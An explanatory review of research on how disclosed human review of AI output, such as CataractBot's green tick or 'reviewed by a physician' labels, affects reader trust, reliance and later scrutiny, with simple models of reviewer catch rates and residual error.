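# How disclosed human review of AI output changes trust and scrutiny

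## What it means to say that a human reviewed AI output

Human review of AI output means that a person examines something an AI system has produced before anyone uses or publishes it, and has the power to change or reject it. Hospitals, publishers and software companies often tell readers about the review with a review label, which may be a phrase such as "reviewed by a physician" or "human-verified", or a tick beside the text. Two practical questions are whether people rely on the labelled output more than the review justifies, and whether those who handle it later check it less carefully because somebody already has.

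*CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot of the same name at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, India, which answers questions from cataract patients and the relatives who look after them. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, writes an answer within seconds from documents that hospital staff chose, and the answer arrives with a question mark on it. The patient's surgeon receives the same text with the question "Is the answer accurate and complete?" and taps Yes or No. If the surgeon taps Yes, a green tick replaces the question mark and the patient gets a message that an expert has verified the answer.

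In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) followed the bot through 24 weeks of ordinary use. It once advised that a "head bath" (washing that includes the hair) was fine 10 days after surgery. A surgeon marked this advice as accurate and complete, but another doctor later rejected it and changed it to "Ideally wait for 2 weeks."

The first surgeon may have missed an error or may have held a laxer view, since Sachdeva and colleagues attribute most such conflicts to doctors' personal preferences. The patient had no way to tell which. In the earlier trial, a senior surgeon clearly made a mistake by approving a hospital phone number with an extra digit, which the bot gave to three people before anyone fixed it.

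### From the output to the later checker

The chain in these cases consists of the AI output, the reviewer, the label, the reader, and a later checker, such as a colleague, an editor or the patient's next doctor.

Some errors in AI output are easy for an expert to spot. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons at two other Sankara branches answer 144 patient questions, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from drafts by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Doctors caught one draft that denied that surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation (they do, for some steps) and another that told patients to fast for six hours, when surgery under local anaesthesia requires only two. Omissions are harder to spot. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a reviewer has to notice something that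 is not on the page. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) adds that a busy clinician must go beyond the patient's question and work through some checklist unprompted.

The reviewer may also see a problem and let it pass. When Sharma and colleagues gave doctors drafts to edit directly, the doctors changed only 34 of 144. One doctor read a draft that allowed a head bath after one week. The doctor would personally have said two weeks, but left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

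Time explains part of this. Those doctors took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when working from a draft. The drafts they changed took 50 seconds each, so nearly all of the saving came from the drafts they left unchanged. These figures imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft of some sixty words, which is long enough to read it but too short to look much up. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, which found that editing an AI draft may take a physician longer than writing the reply. A hospital that adopts AI drafting to save time is in effect relying on doctors to send most drafts unchanged.

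Editing is no guarantee of improvement either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients and drafts notes and messages for a physician to approve. In simulated consultations the overseeing physicians accepted 93.3% of its patient messages, with or without edits. They edited the notes often, yet an independent panel found no statistically significant gain in quality of care afterwards. (Physicians' ratings of documentation are a shaky instrument, so a real gain could have escaped the panel.)

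The label can end up on text that the reviewer never saw. When a CataractBot doctor taps No and types a correction, GPT-4 merges it with the original answer, and the merged version goes to the patient with a green tick. Ramjee and colleagues left the doctor out of that last step to spare doctors a second round of checking. Sachdeva and colleagues later drew 60 corrections at random and found that the bot had incorporated every one properly. This is some reassurance, but zero failures in 60 is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, doctors revised drafts by giving the model a total of 134 instructions. It misapplied five, once deleting the second sentence when a doctor had asked it to remove the third. Unlike CataractBot's doctors, those doctors could see the changes and repair them.

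The reader sees only the mark. One patient's relative told Ramjee and colleagues, "The trust only came when I saw the green tick mark." One surgeon estimated that a tick took a doctor 15 to 20 seconds, which the relative could not have learned from the tick.

The senior surgeon who approved the wrong phone number was reviewing answers that other staff had already handled and deciding which ones the bot should reuse. One slip does not establish that the earlier handling made the surgeon less careful. But a lapse at this stage can affect later answers, because whatever the surgeon approved became source material for the bot. The head-bath correction also became source material, and the bot then told some people 10 days, some two weeks and some "10-14 days".

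### What the word "reviewed" can cover

Reviewers can do very different amounts of work before tapping Yes. The examples below show how several activities that an organisation might call review would apply to the answer "You can take a head bath after 10 days".

| Activity | What the person does | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling pass | Corrects typing and grammar | A wrong number of days, correctly spelled |
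| Skim | Reads once for anything odd | 10 days where 14 is right, since both look normal |
| Fact-check | Compares "10 days" with the hospital's written guidance | Mistakes in the guidance, and whatever the answer omits |
| Expert's full reading | Judges the figure, the wording and what is missing | Whatever the expert does not know |
| Check of a sample | Reads some of the bot's answers, probably not this one | Any error outside the sample |
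| Oversight of the system | Watches approval rates, complaints and source documents | Any error too rare to show in the totals |

The practices in the last two rows may lower the error rate across thousands of answers more than the others do, but they don't count as human review of a particular answer because they don't require anyone to have read it.

The reviewer's qualifications don't settle which row applies, because even a surgeon can skim. For risky messages, *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* sets a much higher standard, under which a designated clinician should look at the relevant evidence independently and record any material corrections. The CataractBot surgeons received citations to the source documents with each answer, so they could have worked that way, but 15 to 20 seconds leaves little time for it.

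A person can accept responsibility for a text without reading it. Press Gazette quotes a publisher's assurance that its named bylines "identify real contributors who take responsibility for that work". But in April 2026 an article on Space Daily, one of the publisher's sites, began with "Now I have all the verified sources I need," a sentence left over from the AI model, so probably no one had read even the opening line before it was published.

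### What real labels tell the reader

UC San Diego Health uses an AI tool from Epic, a maker of medical records software, to draft replies to patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, patients see the line "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name.

The sentence makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is an AI disclosure label, a statement that AI produced or helped to produce the content. From that label alone, the patient would not know whether anyone had checked the message. The second is a review label. An organisation can publish either claim without the other, and the two could well have opposite effects on the reader, so an experiment that tests the whole sentence cannot show which claim caused the result.

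The disclosure also gives patients little information about the review. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale, 2025) describes the disclosure as automated. The only blank in the template is for a name, so the wording is the same whether the reviewer rewrote the whole message or changed one comma. Patients can't tell which "part" the AI wrote, either.

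Doximity, an American online network for physicians, gives more detail about the reviews in its PeerCheck programme, in which physicians assess AI answers to clinical questions. It tells prospective reviewers that users see the reviewers' names and the date of the last review. Doximity's announcement, *PeerCheck™*, lists accuracy, strength of evidence and potential bias as what reviewers should evaluate. The names and date help a reader judge whether the reviewers are in the right specialty and whether the review is stale. They don't show how long the reviewers spent, whether they opened the cited studies, or what changed as a result. Doximity also promises reviewers that they will bear no personal or professional liability, and takes responsibility for the published answer.

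On the product page for its AI tool, Doximity makes the broader claim that "more than 11,000 physician experts" continuously evaluate and improve AI-generated answers through PeerCheck. This describes a workforce and a process. It doesn't imply that one of those experts has seen the tool's reply to a new question, though the physician asking could easily read it that way.

Symbols are no clearer. In CataractBot, a green tick on an answer meant that an expert had approved it or supplied a correction, while a green tick beside the hospital's name marked a verified WhatsApp business account. On the doctors' own screens, a green tick meant that the task was finished, even if the doctor had only passed the question on to a patient coordinator. Fortune (2024) cites Microsoft research on labels for digital media, which found that even the choice between "certified", "verified" and "signed by" can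 significantly change what consumers understand.

### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is a reader's belief that the output or its source is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is acting on the output, so they measure it by behaviour, such as whether the patient washes their hair on day 10. The relative who spoke of the green tick was reporting trust. People can express strong trust and still phone the hospital to check, or express doubts and follow the advice anyway because it is late and nobody else is answering.

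Scrutiny is the effort that a reader or later checker puts into finding errors. It differs from the catch rate, which measures how well a check works as the share of the errors present that it finds. A doctor who corrects six of ten wrong answers has a catch rate of 60%. Approval figures alone are not enough to calculate a catch rate. In the 24-week deployment, experts marked 75.96% of 1,797 answers as accurate and complete and 17.75% as not. Nearly half of the rejected answers were replies of "I don't know", which contained no false statement to catch, and calculating a catch rate would also require an independent count of the errors among the approved answers.

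Overreliance means accepting wrong output, or relying on output more than its error rate justifies. For reviewed output, that rate is the residual error, the share of answers still wrong after review. Residual error depends on how many answers were wrong before review and on the share of those errors the review caught (the catch rate).

It can still be right to trust AI output more because a human reviewed it. In one study that *For the record* cites, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so it would be a mistake to trust the reviewed notes no more than the raw ones. Even without a review label, people's trust doesn't match accuracy well. Consumer Reports cites a 2025 study in which people often rated AI answers to health questions as better even when they were less accurate. For medical chatbots, *But it sounded confident*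 describes the aim as a user who is confident enough to consider the advice and critical enough to question it.

The test is whether reliance rises more than accuracy does. Suppose that 80 of 100 unreviewed answers are right and readers act on 80, and that review raises the number of right answers to 90. If readers now act on 90, their reliance has kept pace. If they act on 99, it has risen by 19 points for a 10-point gain in accuracy. The starting point also matters. If readers acted on only 50 answers before the review and 85 after it, their reliance rose by 35 points, but the gap between reliance and accuracy shrank from 30 points to 5. Totals also hide which answers people acted on. Someone who follows 90 answers, including all 10 wrong ones, has matched the overall accuracy but is worse off than someone who follows the 90 right ones. A label can make people accept more answers, right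 and wrong, without improving their discrimination, which is their ability to tell correct output from incorrect output.

### Compared with what?

The effect of a review label depends on what the reader would otherwise have seen. The alternative to CataractBot's green tick was a question mark, which warned readers to doubt the answer, so the relative's trust jumped from a low starting point. The jump might have been smaller if the alternative had been unmarked text. Hardly any answer in that system was neutral. Four participants told Ramjee and colleagues that they trusted the bot's other unverified answers less after a doctor had corrected one of its answers.

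Reviewed AI output can be better than human work. When the surgeons in *Editing with AI* rated one another's answers without knowing how each had been produced, they judged 14 of the 144 written from scratch to be harmful, against 7 of those edited directly and 5 of those revised by instruction. The comparison is limited because the answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, against more than 330 for the others, and a short reply typed for a study may be worse than what a doctor would tell a real patient. The raters also did not assess the unedited AI drafts as a separate group, so the comparison doesn't show how much the review contributed.

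To isolate the effect of the label, an experimenter has to show identical answers with and without the words "reviewed by a physician". Any difference in reliance is then due to the label. In practice, a review also changes the text, sometimes for the better, and this experiment leaves that improvement out. It can measure how much the label increases reliance, but not whether the increase is too large, because that depends on how many errors a real review would have removed.

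## How much trust a human review warrants

A human review justifies extra trust only so far as it removes errors, so the yardstick is the residual error. Let p be the share of outputs that were wrong before the review and d the reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer fixes every error they catch, the residual error is

p(1 − d).

Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong and the doctor who checks them catches a quarter of the errors. The review raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, so a reader who knew both figures should be five percentage points more confident in a reviewed answer than in an unreviewed one. That gain is the error rate, p, times the share of errors caught, d, so it cannot exceed p. If only 2% of the answers were wrong before review, even a reviewer who caught every error would add only two points.

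Reviewers also introduce errors, for instance by replacing an unfamiliar but correct dose with a familiar wrong one. If the reviewer spoils a share e of the outputs that were right, the residual error becomes

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)e.

Even a small chance of spoiling a correct answer can matter, because correct answers usually far outnumber wrong ones. For example, a reviewer might correct 25% of errors but make 2% of correct answers wrong. If 20% of answers start out wrong, 16.6% are wrong after review, which is an improvement. If only 2% start out wrong, the review raises that share to about 3.5%.

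### When a labelled review does harm

Readers catch errors too. Let c be the reader's catch rate, meaning here the share of wrong answers that the reader recognises and doesn't act on. Setting spoiled answers aside for the moment, the share of all outputs that are wrong and that the reader acts on is

p(1 − d)(1 − c).

The table uses invented numbers for illustration. It covers 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer who catches 25% of the errors. Readers catch 40% of the errors that reach them when there is no label, and 10% when there is one.

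| Situation | Wrong answers reaching readers | Readers' catch rate | Wrong answers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| Review, no label | 150 | 40% | 90 |
| Review with label | 150 | 10% | 135 |

Human review alone reduces the harmful errors that get through from 12% of answers to 9%. Labeling the answers as reviewed raises the figure to 13.5%, which is worse than no review.

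To see when this can happen, write k for the readers' catch rate once they see the label. The labelled review does net harm if p(1 − d)(1 − k) is greater than p(1 − c). The p cancels, so how often the AI is wrong affects the size of the harm but not whether there is any. What remains is

(1 − d)(1 − k) > 1 − c.

At worst, the label makes readers stop checking, so k is zero. The left side is then 1 − d, which exceeds 1 − c only if d is smaller than c. So a labelled review can do net harm only if the reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors than readers of unlabelled output would have caught on their own. If the reviewer in the example had caught 50%, only 100 wrong answers would have reached readers, fewer than the 120 they acted on with no review.

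Rearranging the inequality shows that a weak reviewer leaves readers worse off only if the label also lowers their catch rate, k, below (c − d)/(1 − d), which is 20% in the example. Readers who still catch 25% of errors after seeing the label act on about 113 wrong answers per thousand, fewer than they would with no review, even though the label causes some overreliance.

For a patient and a surgeon, d is probably well above c, since few patients could know that 10 days should have been 14. The dangerous case is more likely when an expert reads something that a hurried colleague has skimmed. It can also arise when the reader knows things that the reviewer doesn't, such as which tablets they actually take.

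The condition is easier to meet if the reviewer spoils answers by changing correct ones to wrong ones. If readers catch these errors as often as others, the net catch rate, d − e(1 − p)/p, replaces d in the inequality. Spoiling 2% of the correct answers lowers the net catch rate by 8 percentage points when 20% of answers start out wrong, and by 98 points when 2% do.

Labels can also keep readers from ignoring correct advice, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Suppose readers ignore 30% of correct unreviewed answers but only 5% of correct answers labeled as reviewed. With the label, they ignore about 43 correct answers instead of 240, but act on 15 more wrong ones. That trade-off may be good for advice on washing hair but terrible for advice on drug doses.

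### Errors that both people miss

In the formula, readers catch the same share of errors whether or not a reviewer has already checked the output. This holds only if the errors the reviewer misses are no harder for readers to catch than the ones the reviewer finds (in statistical terms, the two checks are independent). The missed errors will usually be harder, because a reviewer tends to remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones.

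Suppose that 100 of the 200 wrong answers are obvious, and readers catch 70% of them, while the other 100 are subtle, and readers catch 10%. Overall, readers catch 40%, as before. The reviewer again catches 50 errors, 45 obvious and 5 subtle. Readers now face 55 obvious errors and 95 subtle ones, and they catch 48 of the 150, or 32%. That is eight points lower than before, even though they are trying just as hard. They act on the other 102 wrong answers, compared with the 90 predicted by the formula.

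Shared blind spots therefore shrink the benefit of a review, but they can't make it harmful unless readers also change their behaviour, because 102 is still fewer than 120. The condition that d must be below c still holds, since it compares how the two people would do on the same original set of errors. Anyone who compares catch rates on reviewed and unreviewed output could mistake the drop from 40% to 32% for complacency, so an experiment on complacency has to give both groups the same errors.

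Adding a reviewer helps only if that reviewer catches errors the others miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and the others caught 22 of the 29 it missed. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Human reviewers' misses may overlap more or less than these systems' did, but people can all miss the same error. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate a biology video that put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although the AI judge that the researchers were testing flagged the mistake. A thirteenth rater with the same background would probably not have helped.

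### What reviewers catch

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 people in the United States, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten emissions tables with a figure "according to the AI" for each table, and marked each one as correct or incorrect. The instructions for judging the figures were on the same screen.

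Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about what counts as a valid figure. The study used only a handful of tables, so each rate depends a good deal on which ones the researchers picked, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. It also suggests that human review has no single catch rate, even for one group of people doing one task.

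The same experiment showed how human review can spoil a correct answer. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. To see why it was right, they had to know about two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity.

Beck and colleagues also varied the working conditions. Some participants had to correct any figure they rejected, and they rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for participants who only had to tick a box). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI rejected more correct figures than enthusiasts did, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have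 some other trait that makes them good checkers.

In the main part of their study, Dong and colleagues found that 12 expert raters caught only 44% of the errors planted in an AI's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had made each error by shifting a score by at least two points on a five-point scale. The conditions favoured the raters, who had already watched and scored every video themselves and were told to verify the AI's scores, not copy them. The researchers had also removed any planted error that needed outside knowledge to spot. The raters caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, so they missed nearly half the errors even when the AI gave a five to something that deserved a one, or the reverse.

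The raters also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. In the worst case, a reviewer acts on every objection and makes a correct score wrong each time an objection is mistaken. A reviewer who catches 44% of wrong scores and objects to 10% of correct ones then reduces the number of errors only if more than about 18.5% of the scores were wrong initially. The real break-even point should be lower, because a sensible reviewer would check again before changing a score. Dong and colleagues report that raters seldom revised their own scores even after spotting a wrong AI score. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a rater who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their own score.

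In medicine, researchers have mostly measured instead how well doctors do after seeing wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. (Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system when one's own judgement or a quick check would have done better.) Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

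The physicians who received only clean recommendations named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. But half of the second group's cases also had clean recommendations. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first group did, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. This figure doesn't measure how often physicians caught the AI's errors, since a physician can reach the right diagnosis without reading the AI's recommendation. It does show that 20 hours of training and a free choice about whether to use the AI were not enough to protect the physicians from wrong advice.

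In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers of CORA, an AI system that searches and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA's help.

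That is a clear success for AI as an adviser, but the same data are less encouraging about physicians as reviewers of AI. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. In 48 of these, the physician had started with the right answer and kept it 31 times. In the other 44, the physician had also started with a wrong answer and never corrected it, so d was about 34% (31 of 92). When CORA was right, physicians ended up wrong in 67 of 644 decisions, so e was about 10%. The formula then gives a residual error of 17.4%, compared with the 12.5% physicians would have had if they had copied every CORA answer.

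In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had already committed to a wrong answer and kept it. Someone who read the AI draft without answering first might have accepted the draft, so it would be unfair to call all 67 cases spoiling. But such a reviewer would also have no independent answer to compare with the draft, and might well catch fewer of its errors.

### Why better models are harder to review

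*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, warns that the mere presence of a human can create unwarranted trust. It also describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI called DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and the doctors overseeing it diagnose 80% correctly. The example raises the question of how often the doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones.

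A doctor's review can make an AI's diagnoses less accurate. If DocBot and the doctor make mistakes independently, DocBot is right and the doctor wrong in 18 cases out of 100, while the doctor is right and DocBot wrong in 8. A doctor who overrides DocBot at every disagreement therefore corrects 8 diagnoses and spoils 18. If DocBot improves to 99% accuracy, the same doctor spoils about 25 diagnoses for each one they correct. As the AI improves, a disagreement becomes weaker evidence that it is wrong. To be useful, the doctor needs some other way to tell when DocBot is wrong, perhaps from having examined the patient.

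The test of the AI intake system g-AMIE fits this pattern. The overseeing physicians edited notes written by g-AMIE and by human clinicians, without knowing which were which. The AI's notes listed the right diagnosis first in 81.7% of 60 simulated cases, compared with 63.3% for notes by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for notes by early-career doctors. According to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, the physicians' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about 17% to 20% of cases with human-written notes. With g-AMIE's notes, the edits improved it in 6.7% of cases and lowered it in 21.7%. The 21.7% may overstate the harm, because the physicians often shortened the AI's notes by deleting the reasons for its list of possible diagnoses, and the independent raters may have marked down the missing explanation when the diagnosis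 itself was fine.

Researchers had seen similar results before language models became common in clinics. In-Mind draws on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled experiments on combinations of humans and AI, and on later work by Rieger and colleagues. It concludes that the combination rarely beats the AI alone, and that adding a human tends to reduce accuracy where the AI is the better of the two. The experiments in the meta-analysis used older systems, so their numbers have little bearing on current models, but *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews newer trials with similar results. In a 2025 trial, physicians using GPT-4 managed patients better than physicians without it but took longer, and they did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis over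 conventional resources, but the collaboration was not automatically better than the AI alone.

Good models also make review harder because their errors are rare. Reviewers are regularly reminded why they are checking when one answer in five is wrong, but they may go days without finding an error when only one in two hundred is. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight that draws on psychology, law and computer science, note that people struggle to stay vigilant through long stretches of passive monitoring. They add that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance, and that experts who rely on AI may get too little practice to keep the skills they need to oversee it.

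Even a perfectly disciplined reviewer would have reason to check a better model less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. If an error is present and takes m minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/m), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. On this curve, if errors take a minute to find on average, a doctor who spends 20 seconds on each answer will catch 28% of them.

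The reviewer should keep checking as long as each extra minute saves more than a minute of trouble later. As the search continues, the chance that an error remains falls, so another minute of checking becomes less valuable. The reviewer should stop when that chance reaches m (the minutes it takes to find an error) divided by the extra minutes it takes to deal with a missed error compared with one found in time. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to sort out if it escapes, so the reviewer should stop when the chance reaches 5/590, or about 0.85%.

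The ideal reviewer stops checking at the same remaining error rate however good the AI is. If 20% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer checks each for about 16 minutes and catches 96% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, the reviewer checks each for about 4 minutes and catches 58%. Either way, 0.85% of the drafts are still wrong after review. If the AI's error rate is already below 0.85%, the ideal reviewer doesn't check at all. So a better model saves the reviewer time but doesn't benefit the reader until it is good enough to go unchecked. The improvement from 20% to 2% also lowers d, the share of errors the reviewer catches, from 96% to 58%, which makes it easier for a reader's own catch rate to exceed d.

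This result depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo finds that with other curves the residual error changes as the model improves. Under any curve, though, a reviewer who overestimates the AI will check no longer than a well-informed one and let through at least as many errors. In the example, a reviewer who believes that 2% of drafts are wrong, when 20% actually are, will stop after 4 minutes and leave 8.5% wrong. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked financial briefs of nine figures each. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. Lijo is clear that this is not direct evidence about people. Most of the people in the experiments above did not know the error rate and had to guess.

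Finally, the errors that remain look more like correct answers. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who was already wavering may have been more generous in judging the citations, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a review that only checks whether the sources look right could miss such errors. Adding explanations doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

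### When review works

Human review can still catch most errors. In the best result, from the speech-recognition notes mentioned earlier, significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a catch rate of about 88%, if the reviewers introduced few errors of their own. Labelling such notes as reviewed would do net harm only if readers without the label caught more than 88% of the errors on their own, which is unlikely.

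Review may have done so well there partly because p was so high. Reviewers who find something wrong in most notes have little opportunity to become complacent. Mishearings may also be easier to recognise than errors of medical judgement, since a reviewer who has the recording or remembers the conversation can check the text against it. Time matters too. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note, many times the 15 to 20 seconds that one surgeon allowed for approving a chatbot's answer.

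*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which the same pathologists worked with and without AI assistance. Their accuracy got worse with the AI in only 32 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of these (0.2% of all observations) they had strictly adopted an AI error. Accuracy improved more often than it worsened. This is good evidence that the assistance was safe overall, but weaker evidence of how well the pathologists caught the AI's errors, because the 0.2% is a share of all observations, not just those in which the AI was wrong. If the AI made few errors, the figure could be that low even if the pathologists accepted every one.

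When the physicians who used CORA could see that the citations failed to support a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer 92% of the time. So the problem was not that they always deferred to CORA.

Gaube and colleagues sort these cases by treating oversight as signal detection, which means picking out a faint signal among distractions. They ask whether the reviewer has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. The reviewer must then be able and authorised to act, with an intervention that is practical at that moment. In the emissions experiment, everyone had the information on the screen and mostly noticed a wrong digit, but many failed to interpret a figure that broke the rules. With an omission, the reviewer fails earlier because the page contains nothing to notice. A doctor who sees that an answer is dubious but has thirty more waiting may fail at the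 last step. The framework is a synthesis without new measurements, so it doesn't show how much each condition adds to the share of errors caught. It does explain why adding a second reviewer may achieve little if both reviewers lack the patient's records.

Reviewers here caught between 29% of the smallest errors planted in teaching-video scores and about 88% of errors in dictated notes. If 20% of outputs start out wrong, review at the lower rate leaves about 14% wrong and review at the higher rate leaves about 2.4%, not counting errors the reviewer introduces. Someone who sees only "reviewed by a physician" can't tell which rate is closer to that of the review they are relying on.

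The organisation that publishes the label could find out how often reviewed answers are wrong by having someone audit a sample of them. Lijo calculates that an auditor would have to examine about 300 reviewed answers and find no errors to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. The auditor also needs more time or better information than the reviewer had, because an auditor with the same blind spots will approve the same wrong answers.

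## Whether a review label makes people rely more on AI output

People usually trust AI advice more when they learn that a person was involved in producing it, and some evidence suggests they also follow it more often. In the best experiments, though, the person did more than check the output. For example, a banker had the final say on a recommendation, or a dermatologist gave the advice jointly with the AI. There is less evidence about the effect of simply saying that someone checked the output, and it is less consistent.

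Before chatbots became common, Naomi Aoki ran an online experiment in Japan about AI that prepares nursing care plans. *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021) reports that this assurance increased the public's trust in the AI. Testing whether it also changes how people act requires giving them a decision to make.

### The savings bank experiment

The most detailed evidence on behaviour comes from one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering personal loans as a new investment for its customers. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict whether a borrower would default. The network used seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, and was right for about 73% of loans outside its training data.

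Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, once alone and again after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk. They had the final say on whether to recommend investing, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Seeing the AI's estimate raised their agreement with its recommendations from just under 60% to 70%, but did not measurably change their accuracy. Their final recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a gap that could be due to chance.

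In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers in two branches. The final analysis covers 130 people, who each had €100 per loan to invest or keep. They decided on each of ten loans, first without advice and then with it, and a lottery paid some of them the actual outcome of one decision. The researchers told 45 customers that the advice came from AI, 42 that it came from a bank manager working with AI, and 43 that it came from a bank manager. The last two groups received identical advice and differed only in whether the researchers told them about the AI.

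On four of the loans, the AI's advice and the banker's final advice were the same. Customers followed this advice in 79.2% of decisions when they knew a banker was involved, and in 68.3% when they thought it came from AI alone. In a regression that adjusted for factors such as age, attitude to risk and the customer's first decision, the difference was 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5 to 24.5.

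That is a large effect on decisions with real money at stake. However, the advice on all four loans was right. The borrowers repaid where it recommended investing and defaulted where it didn't. So the comparison shows that customers accepted more good advice, but not whether they would also have accepted more bad advice.

The regression covers all ten loans, three of which came with wrong advice, but its 15.5-point estimate depends on the same four loans as the raw figures. The regression gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline. On the other six loans, the two groups received different advice, so they share no baseline and those loans can't show a difference between the groups.

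Yang and colleagues also found that a banker's involvement mattered more for riskier loans, where it raised reliance by 21.3 points, than for safer ones, where the 9.4-point increase could be due to chance. But only four loans were usable, and both risky ones came with advice not to invest, while both safe ones came with advice to invest. The difference may therefore arise because bankers are more persuasive when they advise against investing.

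The customers also read different descriptions of their adviser. Both groups that knew about the AI learned that it had identified 70% of the defaulting borrowers in a test. But only customers with a banker involved read that the bank manager's commission was designed to ensure that recommendations were in their financial interest. That assurance is a good reason to rely on an adviser whether or not anyone checked the AI's work, and phrases like "reviewed by a physician" don't include it.

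Finally, customers read that the bank manager always decided on the final recommendation and was free to disagree with the AI, which goes beyond a reviewer's usual role. People may respond more strongly to hearing that a professional made a decision than to hearing that a professional approved a draft.

### The same advice with the same stated accuracy

Yang and colleagues removed several of these problems in a 2024 online experiment. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed data from 87. Participants judged the same ten loans, but this time everyone received identical advice, three pieces of which were wrong. One group was told that the adviser was an AI, and the other that it was a banker who had worked with an AI. The two descriptions were similar and nearly equal in length, and both groups read that their adviser was right in about 70% of cases.

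Participants followed the advice in 71% of decisions when a banker was involved and in 65% when it came from AI alone. The adjusted difference was 7.1 points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 13. This is less than half the estimate from the bank, but the samples are so small that the two results are statistically compatible. The researchers excluded ten people who misidentified their adviser, seven of them from the AI group, which may have made the groups slightly less comparable.

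So people relied more on the advice with a banker involved, even though they had read the same accuracy figure for both advisers. The extra reliance was probably an improvement for most of them rather than overreliance. Because rejecting advice about a loan means doing the opposite of what it recommends, someone who knows nothing else about the loan will be right most often by following 70%-accurate advice every time. Both groups followed it less often than that.

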